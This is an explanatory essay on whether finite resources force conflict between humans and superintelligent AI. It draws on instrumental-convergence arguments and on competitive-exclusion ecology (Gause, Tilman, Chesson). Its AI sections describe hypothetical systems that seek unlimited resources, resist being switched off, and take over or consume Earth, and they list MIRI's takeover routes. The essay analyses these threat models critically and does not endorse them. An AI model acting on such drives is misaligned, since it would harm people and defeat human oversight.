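# Does competition for finite resources force conflict between humans and advanced AI?

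## What is the argument that finite resources lead to conflict?

Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence to endanger humans even if nobody designs it to do harm, and the resource argument is one of the main reasons they give. In the common version, humans and sufficiently capable AI systems must end up fighting over matter, energy and land because both need them and the supply is finite. The AI in question is usually a superintelligence, which Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) as an AI better than every human at every mental task. MIRI is a research group that wants a worldwide halt to building such systems.

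Ecologists have spent about a century studying the related question of what happens when two populations live off one limited supply. Sometimes one dies out, but often both persist, and in many cases neither ever attacks the other. The common version's claim that competition must lead to conflict therefore needs checking. The people who developed the argument stated it more carefully, so their version is the one to test.

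### From almost any goal to more resources

The first step of the argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in a conference volume in early 2008) argues that AI systems with harmless goals will still tend towards harmful behaviour unless their designers take care to prevent it. Here, a system has a goal if it picks the actions most likely to bring about some outcome, whatever that outcome is and however the system works internally. It doesn't need to have feelings.

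In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk, Omohundro (2009) uses the unthreatening example of a robot that plays chess. If the robot can rewrite its own software, it has a strong reason to do so, because a better algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence. A careless rewrite might change its goal, so it also has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is. Omohundro expects such a system to end up with a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel without ending up better off.

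Suppose the robot scores outcomes by how much chess it plays. Being off scores very low because it then plays no chess. Having more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) scores high because they help with almost any goal, including chess. The score doesn't include anyone else's welfare, so in Omohundro's words, "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt".

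Omohundro called these tendencies drives and defined them as present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves designers some room to counteract them. In the abstract of a companion paper on self-improving AI, Omohundro (2007) wrote more bluntly that the drive for resources leads to competitive behaviour and to "rapid physical expansion and imperialism".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so we can't count on a very intelligent machine being kind. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims improve the odds of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims include acquiring resources and staying in existence.

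Bostrom thought it quite unwarranted to hope that a machine without human social motives would stop acquiring resources once it had enough computing power to run its own mind. People accumulate wealth largely for social reasons, such as status and mates, but a machine with mature technology could use raw matter and energy for nearly any purpose, including faster thinking, backup copies and stronger defences. Such projects "could easily consume far more than one planet's worth of resources". Acquiring more would also become far easier. Once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself using materials it finds, a single successful launch would give it access to a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend that planet or to compute better plans for it.

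He applied the argument even to a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using extra resources to check that there really were 32, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything else it valued. Whether real systems would behave like this is disputed, but the example shows why a system with a modest goal might still use a lot of resources.

This argument applies most clearly to what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. Agents facing others of similar power may find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes. Bostrom conceded that the strategic complications were not well understood, a major qualification that summaries of the argument can easily omit.

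Bostrom's conclusion was stronger by the time of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, quotes the book's claim that "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe. Gallow tested the reasoning with decision theory and was not persuaded. He would give no better than even odds that an agent with randomly chosen desires chooses to acquire resources. However, part of his analysis covers one-off choices, which seem the wrong cases to test, because resources are useful for putting an agent in a better position later.

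### From more resources to the whole Earth

An AI could have a reason to acquire more resources without having a reason to take the ones people live on. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement that a superintelligence would have both. One page of the supplement, *Instrumental Convergence*, describes a superintelligence that cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things". Healthy, free human beings would not be the best means to any of them, and no quantity of resources would be enough for some of them, so the superintelligence would do better by keeping the whole universe than by sharing it.

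On The Great Simplification, Soares argued that most objectives go better in a transformed world, and that humans would not survive most transformations because they tolerate only a narrow band of conditions. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, therefore predicts that if companies rush ahead, the most likely outcome is that "the AI consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end".

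A powerful AI could come into conflict with humans over resources without any malice. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI that values only paperclips. According to a summary of the argument that the economist Bryan Caplan answered on Econlib (2016), sparing a human life would mean "a number of foregone paperclips" for such a machine. This is an opportunity cost, like the one a developer counts when a field is left undeveloped.

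The solar system is so large that an AI could leave Earth alone, but Yudkowsky argues that whether it would do so depends almost entirely on what it wants and hardly at all on the size of the solar system. In a thread first posted on Twitter, he noted that Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not give a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or some 800 gigawatts for everyone alive, which an AI with a whole star at its disposal could easily supply if it wanted to.

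Soares also argues, in his essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an indifferent AI can harvest both the Sun and the living things on Earth, provided the living things yield more energy than it takes to collect them. He adds that if the AI encloses the Sun in solar collectors, the biosphere freezes even if the AI doesn't harvest it.

This argument works as a reply to "space is big", but it assumes, as Yudkowsky points out, that at least one superintelligence will keep expanding until it takes all the sunlight instead of settling for a few gigawatts. The Arnault comparison can't support that assumption, because it starts with Arnault already having $170 billion.

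### Competition, displacement and conflict

Discussions of this argument often treat several different outcomes as one, so the terms need pinning down.

Two parties compete when each one's use of a resource leaves less for the other. Two farms that pump from the same aquifer compete, even if the farmers have never met. Displacement means that one party loses the resources it needs. It can happen without force, as when newcomers with better salaries bid up the rents on a street and a family has to leave. Conflict requires force or coercion by at least one party, as when a man threatens his neighbour over a parking space. If the neighbour keeps parking there, conflict has occurred without displacement.

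A situation is zero-sum if, in every possible outcome, one party gains exactly what the other loses. A poker game for cash between two friends is zero-sum when only the money counts, because every euro one wins is a euro the other loses. If the game could also end in a quarrel that leaves both worse off, the situation as a whole is not zero-sum.

In ecology, a population's niche is the conditions and resources it needs to persist, together with its effects on them. For example, moss on a garden wall needs shade and damp, and it keeps the wall damp by holding rainwater against the brick. Both those needs and that effect are part of its niche.

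### The argument in six steps

With those terms the argument comes apart into separate claims, each open to its own test.

| Step | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. The resources are finite. | What changes when a competitor can reshape its environment? |
| 2. Humans and AI systems use the same ones. | How far do humans and AI need the same resources? |
| 3. One party's use deprives the other. | When can competitors share limited resources? |
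| 4. The stronger party keeps expanding. | Would AI systems keep expanding until humans had nothing left? |
| 5. The weaker party is displaced. | When does one competitor drive another to extinction? What happened when species met stronger competitors? Would trade or mutual dependence protect humans? |
| 6. Displacement comes through conflict. | Does a clash over resources lead to fighting? |

Physics guarantees some version of step 1, though the amount of resources within reach depends on technology. The argument establishes competition, in the sense above, by step 3, but only step 6 is about fighting. Step 5 draws on historical parallels, including the roboticist Hans Moravec's comparison of humans with the South American marsupials that met placental mammals from the north.

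Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not claim that step 1 alone leads to step 6. Omohundro expects AI systems to have the drives he describes unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom's paper ends with a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would turn on humanity if it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying humans than by cooperating with them. That condition covers most of steps 4 to 6. Besides scarcity, these writers assume an agent that is indifferent to people, wants unlimited resources and is strong enough to win. The common version of the argument reaches the same conclusion without stating these three assumptions.

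The steps also help distinguish dangers that have little to do with one another. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger, describes three ways in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity. The first is resource extraction, because air, sunlight, water, food and the human body all consist of matter or energy that the superintelligence could use for other projects. This is the danger that the six-step argument describes. The second is competition for control. People who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, so the existing one has a motive to stop them even if it has no use for anything humans consume. The third is infrastructure proliferation, in which machinery that copies itself exponentially gives off so much waste and heat that Earth becomes uninhabitable within a few months.

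In that last case, humans lose their niche because of another population's effects on it. The AI need not want anything that humans use, which bypasses step 2, or attack anyone, which bypasses step 6. Humans could therefore be displaced even if the resource argument fails, and showing that they are in danger of displacement is not enough to show that there will be a fight.

### Why finite does not mean zero-sum

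Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts gives an example that isolates step 3. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Their goals seem compatible, since all things could be red cubes, but the two are probably at odds if either project might fail for lack of energy.

Suppose there are 100 objects, and that painting an object takes one unit of energy, as does cutting one. With 200 units, both people get everything they want. With 120 units, 20 objects can be painted and all 100 can still be cut, but each further object painted leaves one more uncut. The goals now compete because there is less energy, even though neither person's goal has changed and neither has come to dislike the other.

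They could still split the energy evenly, for 60 red things and 60 cubes. If the one who wants red things finds a paint that takes half a unit per object, 50 units will turn everything red and leave 70 for cutting, so both get more from the same 120 units. Grace's warning applies to agents that maximize, always doing whatever raises their score. Such an agent can use anything that gives it more influence over the outcome, so it may run short of energy much sooner than if it only needed energy for painting. She notes that some goals are easy to satisfy and avoid the problem.

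The same is true when fighting is an option. Suppose two farmers have ten hectares between them and their payoffs are measured in tonnes of grain, again with invented figures. If they don't fight, they can dig a shared drainage ditch, which raises the harvest. A raid damages some of the crop, and a feud keeps both farmers out of the fields.

| | B keeps the peace | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | A 6, B 6 (total 12) | A 1, B 8 (total 9) |
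| **A fights** | A 8, B 1 (total 9) | A 3, B 3 (total 6) |

The land is ten hectares in every box, but the total harvest ranges from 6 to 12. Both farmers prefer the top left box to the bottom right one, which would be impossible in a zero-sum game. The total benefit people get from a fixed stock of resources can therefore vary.

The farmers may still fight. Farmer A does better by fighting whether B is peaceful (8 tonnes against 6) or fights (3 against 1). The same is true for B, so two sensible farmers can end up with the worst combined outcome, 3 tonnes each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If raiding were harder, so that it brought in 5 tonnes instead of 8, peace could hold as long as each farmer expected the other to be peaceful.

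The research analyst Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to AI early on, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010). He argued that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on what the AI expects from cooperation compared with conflict. A system that might beat humanity but cannot be confident of it is less likely to win a fight than a system that is confident, and it also has less reason to start one. Bargaining theory addresses why parties sometimes fight even when both stand to lose.

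Shulman's point is less reassuring if the system is sure to win. Suppose farmer A is much better at farming than B, can take all ten hectares without a struggle, and can harvest 14 tonnes working alone. That is more than the two ever produced by cooperating, but B gets nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares expect roughly this situation. *Its Favorite Things*, the supplement's page on hopes that a superintelligence would spare humanity, gives two central replies to those hopes, that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

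## When does one competitor drive another to extinction?

Step 5 of the resource argument is that the weaker party loses what it needs to live. In the extreme case, which ecologists call competitive exclusion, one population disappears because another makes more effective use of a limiting resource that both depend on. A limiting resource is the one that runs short first and so keeps a population from growing. Exclusion depends on a few quantities that ecologists can often measure, which need not include strength in a fight.

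### Volterra's mathematics

In 1926 the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra worked out what should happen when two species eat the same food and otherwise leave each other alone. Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), explained the reasoning to biologists. Each individual of species 1 reduces the available food by some amount h₁, and each individual of species 2 reduces it by h₂. With N₁ individuals of the first and N₂ of the second, the total reduction is

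F = h₁N₁ + h₂N₂

Each species also has a growth rate per head when the food is untouched (b) and a sensitivity to lost food (λ). The rates at which the two populations change, written dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt, are then

dN₁/dt = N₁(b₁ − λ₁F)

dN₂/dt = N₂(b₂ − λ₂F)

Each species grows as long as F is below its limit, which is b₁/λ₁ for species 1 and b₂/λ₂ for species 2. Suppose those limits are 6 and 5. While F is under 5, both populations grow and eat more, so F rises. When F is above 6, both shrink and eat less, so F falls. F therefore ends up between 5 and 6, where species 1 grows and species 2 shrinks. Species 2 eventually dies out, and species 1 levels off with F at 6.

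Even a small difference between the two species' limits, such as 6 versus 5.99, eventually drives one of them extinct, though more slowly than a large difference would. Both can survive only if their limits match exactly, and Wang and Liu (2019), in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*, point out that this has essentially no chance of happening.

### Gause's test tubes

Georgy Gause, a biologist in Moscow, tested this on *Paramecium*, a group of single-celled pond organisms that eat bacteria. He put 20 *Paramecium aurelia* and 20 *Paramecium caudatum* into a tube with 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution and a standard dose of one kind of bacterium, which couldn't multiply in that liquid. Other tubes held each species alone. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge, drew off the old liquid and added fresh food. Every other day he also rinsed the cells to remove their waste. Before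 each change he stirred the culture, took out a tenth of it, counted the cells in that sample and destroyed them. The experiment used 21 tubes, including some with a third species, and ran for 25 days.

In the mixed tubes, *P. aurelia* displaced *P. caudatum*. Gause then repeated the experiment with less food and better control of acidity, which made the cause easier to see. He measured populations by volume, because a *P. aurelia* cell is less than half the size of a *P. caudatum* cell. Growing alone, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64. Doubling the food roughly doubled both figures, so food was limiting both populations.

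By these numbers, a unit of *P. caudatum* needed about 1.64 times as much food as a unit of *P. aurelia*. On the fifth day the mixed culture held roughly 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. In *P. aurelia* equivalents, that is 65 + (25 × 1.64) = 106, almost exactly what the food could support. From then on, one species could grow only if the other shrank. Gause's daily sample removed a tenth of each species, and *P. aurelia* took up more of the freed capacity because it bred faster (1.12 per head per day against 0.79), until *P. caudatum* was gone.

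Either *P. aurelia* or *P. caudatum* could have the advantage, depending on whether fast growth or tolerance of waste mattered more. Gause suspected that *P. aurelia* had led because waste products from the bacterium he had chosen as food slowed *P. caudatum* down. In later cultures without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* had the higher growth rate, while *P. aurelia* coped better with accumulated waste.

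*Ingredients for protist coexistence*, a modern follow-up to Gause's work, credits him with showing in 1935 that *P. caudatum* could coexist with a different species, *Paramecium bursaria*. The usual explanation is that they ate different food. *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources*, a Macmillan textbook page, says *P. caudatum* fed mainly on floating bacteria and *P. bursaria* mainly on yeast. But *P. bursaria* also carries green algae inside its cell, which may supply it with sugars and release chemicals that affect its neighbours, so diet may not fully explain why the two species coexisted.

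In *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?*, Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes (2016) fed *P. aurelia* eight yeasts and found that it swallowed them but couldn't grow on them. They suspect that stray bacteria were feeding the *Paramecium* in Gause's yeast cultures. Their criticism applies to his predator-prey work but not to the exclusion experiment, which used bacteria as food from the start.

### The four possible outcomes

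Volterra's species interact only through shared food. A more general pair of equations, named after Volterra and the American scientist Alfred Lotka, lets each species hold the other back by any means:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − a₁₁N₁ − a₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − a₂₂N₂ − a₂₁N₁)

N₁ and N₂ are again the sizes of the two populations, t is time, and r₁ and r₂ are the species' per-head growth rates when both are rare. The four a's measure how much crowding by one individual reduces these rates, as a fraction of r₁ or r₂. Each individual of species 1 slows its own species by a₁₁ and species 2 by a₂₁. Each individual of species 2 slows its own species by a₂₂ and species 1 by a₁₂.

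These coefficients can correspond to something physical. Gause grew two yeasts that stop growing when too much of their own alcohol builds up. With some oxygen in the culture, a unit of *Schizosaccharomyces* slowed *Saccharomyces* 1.25 times as much as a unit of *Saccharomyces* did, and it also made 1.25 times as much alcohol. Without oxygen, it slowed *Saccharomyces* 3.05 times as much but made only 2.08 times as much alcohol, so alcohol couldn't explain the whole effect. The yeasts were competing by polluting the liquid they shared while they still had sugar to spare.

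To find out who survives, let one species settle down alone and then add a few individuals of the other. Species 2 on its own stops growing when 1 − a₂₂N₂ = 0, which means at N₂ = 1/a₂₂. A few newcomers of species 1 are too scarce to crowd anybody, so the a₁₁N₁ term is close to zero and they grow at a rate per head of

r₁(1 − a₁₂/a₂₂)

This is positive if a₁₂ is smaller than a₂₂. Species 1 can therefore get started if each individual of species 2 slows the growth of species 1 less than it slows the growth of species 2. Likewise, species 2 can get started if a₂₁ is smaller than a₁₁. Each condition can hold or fail, so there are four combinations.

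| | Species 2 can grow when rare (a₂₁ < a₁₁) | Species 2 can't grow when rare (a₂₁ > a₁₁) |
|---|---|---|
| **Species 1 can grow when rare (a₁₂ < a₂₂)** | Stable coexistence | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| **Species 1 can't grow when rare (a₁₂ > a₂₂)** | Species 2 excludes species 1 | One excludes the other, and a large enough head start decides which |

The equations that people cite for exclusion also allow coexistence, as long as each species limits itself more than it limits the other. In the bottom right box, whichever species is well established keeps the other out, so neither is better in any absolute sense.

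Balciunas (2007), in *The logistic equation and a critique of the theory of natural selection*, describes a borderline case as a fifth outcome. If two species are identical in their effects, neither drives out the other and any mixture can persist. Gause's *Paramecium* figures fit this case exactly if only food consumption counts. A unit of *P. caudatum* uses 1/64 of the food, whether the effect is measured on its own species or on *P. aurelia*, and a unit of *P. aurelia* likewise uses 1/105. On that assumption, the equations alone predict that neither species drives out the other.

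The tie breaks once the calculation includes Gause's sampling. If both populations steadily lose a tenth of their members each day, *P. aurelia* can keep growing until the two species together have taken up about 91% of the food, but *P. caudatum* can grow only until they have taken up about 87%. *P. aurelia* therefore drives *P. caudatum* to extinction, even though both species lose the same proportion of their members. This is Volterra's argument again, with limits of 91 and 87 instead of 6 and 5.

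### Tilman's R* rule

Crowding coefficients describe how much two species harm each other but don't explain why. The American ecologist David Tilman explained competition in terms of the resource itself. Simha (2022) summarises his rule: when several species compete for the same resource, the one that can persist at the lowest level of that resource outcompetes the others. The lowest level at which a species can persist is called its R*.

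Calculating it takes three numbers. Let r be the fastest rate at which a population can grow on unlimited food, before deaths. Let m be the rate at which it loses members, and let K be the amount of food at which growth runs at half its maximum. With an amount R of food available, a common growth formula is rR/(K + R), which rises steeply at first and then flattens out. The population just holds steady when growth equals losses:

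rR*/(K + R*) = m

Multiplying out gives rR* = mK + mR*, and therefore

R* = mK/(r − m)

This works only if r is larger than m. Otherwise the population shrinks however much food there is.

Suppose species A has r = 1 and K = 4, species B has r = 2 and K = 18, and both have m = 0.2. A's R* is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and B's is 3.6/1.8 = 2. The table shows each species' growth rate per head, after losses, at different amounts of food.

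| Food available | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.09 |

B grows almost twice as fast as A when food is plentiful, so it looks like the likely winner early on. But once the two populations have eaten the food down to 2, B stops growing while A continues, and A's further growth takes the food below what B needs. A's population levels off when the food reaches 1, and B dies out.

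The winner also depends on the death rate, m. If m rises to 0.8 for both species, A's R* becomes 16 and B's becomes 12, so B now wins. A high death rate favours the species that can replace its members more quickly, even when the rate is the same for both.

Tilman tested the idea on diatoms, single-celled algae that need phosphate, as well as silicate for their glassy shells. He first measured each species separately. *Asterionella formosa* reached half its maximum growth rate at about 0.04 micromoles of phosphate per litre, while *Cyclotella meneghiniana* needed about 0.25. *Asterionella* needed more silicate, at 3.9 micromoles per litre compared with 1.4 for *Cyclotella*. *Asterionella* should therefore win when both lack phosphate, and *Cyclotella* when both lack silicate.

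He then grew the two species together in 76 long-running experiments, published in 1977, and the results fitted those predictions. Both species persisted when each ran short of a different nutrient. The same model accounted for almost three quarters of the variation in the two species' relative abundance along a stretch of Lake Michigan where nutrient levels varied.

Other experiments with plankton mostly agree with the rule. Ecologists have tested it less often on larger organisms, partly because it is hard to arrange for only one resource to matter. The rule also assumes that individuals take up resources in proportion to their size. A plant that overtops its neighbours breaks that assumption, because it gets far more than its share of the light. In such a contest, taking the resource first can matter more than being able to live on very little of it.

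### Hardin's four words and what they assume

The best-known version of the principle is "Complete competitors cannot coexist." Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, chose this wording knowing that all four words were ambiguous, because he didn't think ecologists yet understood the idea's exact limits. He meant that if two populations that don't interbreed live in the same place and occupy the same niche, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other will eventually go extinct. He thought naming the idea after Gause was a mistake, because the Californian naturalist Joseph Grinnell had stated it clearly in 1904 and Gause himself credited the theory to others.

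Hardin illustrated competitive exclusion with an imaginary bank with only two customers, one earning 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes away one million, in proportion to what each holds. The customer with the higher rate eventually ends up with all the money.

The example is sound, but "eventually" can mean a very long time. If the two customers start with equal savings and interest accrues once a year, the share held by the customer with the lower rate takes about 47,000 years to fall to 1%. Hardin's phrase about multiplying faster also needs qualifying, because species B in the example above multiplies faster than A whenever food is abundant and still loses. The outcome depends on how fast each competitor grows at the level of scarcity they create together.

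All of these results depend on conditions that Gause went to a lot of trouble to arrange.

| Assumption | How Gause's tubes met it | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| One limiting resource | One kind of bacterium was the only food | Each species runs short of something different |
| Constant supply | The same dose arrived every day | Changing conditions favour each species in turn |
| Fixed traits | He used pure lines for a few weeks | The losing species evolves or learns another way to live |
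| A well-mixed environment | He used small tubes of liquid and stirred them | The weaker species holds out where the stronger one is absent |
| Enough time | Both species could more than double in a day | A disturbance interrupts the process before it finishes |
| Growth that tracks resources | Twice the food supported about twice the population | Cold, disease or predators limit numbers before food does |

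Outside the laboratory, some of these conditions usually fail, which is one reason Wang and Liu can describe exclusion as rarely observed in natural ecosystems. Plants in the high Arctic are an example of the last row. *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Savile, 1960) reported that severe physical conditions there often override competition, and that related species with extremely similar needs frequently grow together.

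Girel and Richard (2026), in *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource*, modelled two populations living off a single resource whose members age, like prey that grow from juveniles into adults. The two populations could coexist stably if they consumed members of different ages. The model assumes a constant inflow of new resource, which Girel and Richard say is less common in ecology but suits a resource that people supply, such as a plantation crop or an industrial by-product.

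The mathematical proofs depend on their assumptions. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, showed that earlier attempts to prove that species can't outnumber resources all assumed that growth rises in a straight line with resources. They built a model without this restriction in which any number of species can live on four resources. Wang and Liu relaxed a different assumption, that a population's growth depends only on how much prey is left. In their model, two consumers sometimes chase the same item of prey, so growth also depends on how many consumers there are. Two species could then persist at steady numbers on one resource.

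The assumption of fixed traits looks especially doubtful for humans and AI systems. Hardin applied the principle to business and noticed that people act to prevent exclusion. A firm that expects to lose an unrestrained contest may form a cartel or bring out a slightly different product, and governments pass laws against monopolies. Unlike a *Paramecium*, a person can foresee exclusion and change the rules, and a planning AI could too. Either might also alter the supply of the resource.

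### Is the principle circular?

It is hard to see what evidence could count against the competitive exclusion principle. If two similar species live together for years, its supporters conclude that the species must differ in some unnoticed way, and they keep looking until they find a difference. If one species dies out, they count that as confirmation.

Hardin knew of this objection and quoted earlier critics who had warned of "a circular process". He accepted that no observation could prove or disprove the principle by itself, but replied that the same is true of Newton's first law, under which a body moves in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Gravity acts everywhere, so no real body moves in a perfectly straight line, and a curved path just shows that a force is present. Physicists test the law as part of a larger theory, and Hardin wanted ecologists to test the principle the same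 way.

*Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply published in the same journal four months later, found little justification for the principle as people usually stated it. It warned that "a trite maxim like this" could lead researchers to neglect important evidence.

This criticism of the slogan seems right. Any two species differ somehow, so a difference found after the fact explains very little. The comparison with Newton helps only if the larger theory makes predictions that could fail. Newton's did, but ecology in 1960 made far fewer. Hardin admitted that ecologists generally couldn't predict which of two species would win, and he cited Thomas Park's experiments with flour beetles. For more than a decade, Park had kept two species together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions it wasn't always the same one, however carefully his team controlled the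 experiment.

Tilman's method avoids this circularity. A researcher measures R* for each species grown alone, predicts the winner, and only then puts the two together. If the species with the higher R* wins, the prediction has failed, and nobody can save it by calling the survivor the better competitor after the fact. Anyone who applies the principle to humans and AI similarly needs to show that both depend on the same limiting resource and that one can persist at a level of it that the other can't. Calling them complete competitors and deducing that one must disappear assumes both points without showing them.

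### Exclusion without a fight

In Volterra's equations and the R* model, one species eliminates another by eating the food they share, without attacking it. The losing species starves or fails to replace its dead. In Gause's experiments, *Paramecium aurelia* eliminated *P. caudatum* this way, by eating the bacteria both fed on. Hardin warned against reading the competitive exclusion principle as a claim that nature is everywhere "red in tooth and claw".

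In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the coefficients a₁₂ and a₂₁ include harm of every kind. Poison or violence would make them larger, just as greater appetite would. Park's beetles eat each other's eggs, so his results aren't a pure case of competition for food. But the equations give the same outcomes if all the harm comes from using up food, so those outcomes don't require aggression.

Step 5 of the resource argument could therefore hold even if step 6 fails, as it would in Soares's example of an AI that encloses the Sun in solar collectors. A promise that an AI will never attack humans would not protect them from that.

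Gause also studied what happens when one species attacks another, which he treated as a separate problem. He added *Didinium*, a single-celled hunter, to tubes of *P. caudatum*. When the prey had nowhere to hide, the hunters ate them all and then starved. When he left some sediment at the bottom as a refuge, the results varied from tube to tube. In one batch of 25 tubes, the hunters had died out in eight after six days, and only the prey were left.

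## When can competitors share limited resources?

Under the Lotka–Volterra equations, two populations can live off one limited supply indefinitely if each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. Each can then recover when it becomes rare, and ecologists call their coexistence stable.

The ecologist Peter Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) is an influential account of why some competing species can coexist stably and others can't. It distinguishes two kinds of difference between competitors. The niche difference is the degree to which each species limits itself more than it limits the other. The fitness difference is how much better one species competes overall, leaving niche differences aside. (Fitness here describes a whole species, not the number of offspring one animal leaves.) Coexistence is stable when the niche difference outweighs the fitness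 difference.

### The coexistence inequality

Both quantities follow from the four crowding coefficients (a₁₂, for instance, is the harm that an individual of species 2 does to species 1). The niche overlap, written with the Greek letter rho, is

ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁ / a₁₁a₂₂)

An overlap of 0 means that at least one species has no effect on the other. An overlap of 1 means that, on average, the two harm each other as much as they harm themselves. The niche difference is 1 − ρ. The fitness ratio is

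k = √(a₂₁a₂₂ / a₁₁a₁₂)

and it is above 1 when species 1 is the better competitor. Both species persist if

ρ < k < 1/ρ

This inequality is the earlier condition in a different form. Multiplying ρ by k gives a₂₁/a₁₁, and dividing ρ by k gives a₁₂/a₂₂, so the inequality holds exactly when both ratios are below 1. The new form makes it easier to see how large a fitness difference the species can have at a given overlap and still coexist. In Chesson's example in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, the overlap is 2/3, so one species must be more than 1.5 times as fit as the other to exclude it. With complete overlap, any fitness advantage is enough.

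Suppose each species would reach a population of 1 (in thousands, say) if it lived alone, so a₁₁ = a₂₂ = 1, and species 2 has a fairly mild effect on species 1, with a₁₂ = 0.5. The table shows where the two populations settle as species 1 does more harm to species 2.

| a₂₁ | ρ | k | 1/ρ | Species 1 | Species 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
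| 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 0.74 | 1.48 | 1.35 | 1 | 0 |

When a₂₁ is 0.8, the fitness ratio of 1.26 is well within its limits and both species persist, but species 2 is only a third as numerous as it would be alone. At 0.95, it falls to about a tenth. The outcome is still stable, because if a bad winter reduces species 2 further, it recovers to a tenth. At 1.1, the fitness ratio has passed 1/ρ, and species 2 dies out.

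Stable coexistence can therefore still harm the weaker side greatly. In *Species coexistence in a changing world*, Valladares, Bastias and colleagues (2015) make the related point that fitness differences decide which species dominates even when both survive. If a stronger competitor cut the human population to a tenth of its present size, ecologists would still count the result as stable coexistence, as long as people could recover from any further losses. Showing that humans and AI could coexist in this sense would rule out extinction but not large-scale displacement.

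### Dividing up the resources

The most familiar way to get a niche difference is to eat different things. Chesson explains overlap with a model by the American ecologist Robert MacArthur, in which it depends on how similar two diets are. Take two foods, seeds and insects, that are equally nourishing, equally abundant and equally quick to regrow. Species 1 eats three units of seeds for every unit of insects, and species 2 does the reverse. Their overlap is

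ρ = (3×1 + 1×3) / √((3² + 1²)(1² + 3²)) = 6/10 = 0.6

If species 2 ate twice as much of both foods, the overlap would still be 0.6, because appetite counts towards fitness rather than overlap. In this model, a species is fitter if it can gather more food when food is plentiful, needs less to maintain itself, or suffers less when food runs short. Foods that regrow slowly count more towards the overlap than foods that regrow fast, because eating them causes a longer shortage.

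Algae can't split their food like this, because every cell needs several nutrients at once. Species can still coexist if those with a lower R* for one nutrient have a higher R* for another, as Tilman's diatoms did for phosphate and silicate.

Suppose species A needs at least 1 unit of phosphate and 4 of silicate, while species B needs at least 3 of phosphate and 2 of silicate. Once the two have drawn the water down to 3 units of phosphate and 4 of silicate, both populations just hold steady, with A limited by silicate and B by phosphate. If A becomes more common and its cells take up mostly silicate, they deplete the nutrient that limits A, and its population falls back. If they took up mostly phosphate, they would starve B instead, and whichever species had the larger head start would win. Hawlena (2022), in *Coexistence research requires more interdisciplinary communication*, states the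 general requirement that each species must have the greater impact on the resource that most limits it.

Whether the two species can coexist also depends on the supply of each nutrient. If enough phosphate washes in from a farm upstream, silicate becomes the only nutrient in short supply and B excludes A, although neither species has changed.

Animals can also divide a resource by where they look for it. In 1958 MacArthur published a study of five species of warbler, small birds that all ate insects in the same spruce forests of the north-eastern United States. He split the trees into zones by height and distance from the trunk, and timed how long the birds spent in each. The Cape May warbler, for example, fed mainly on the outer branches near the top, and the bay-breasted warbler mainly in the middle of the tree. MacArthur didn't remove any of the species to see whether the others moved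 into its zone, so his observations don't show that dividing the trees kept all five species alive.

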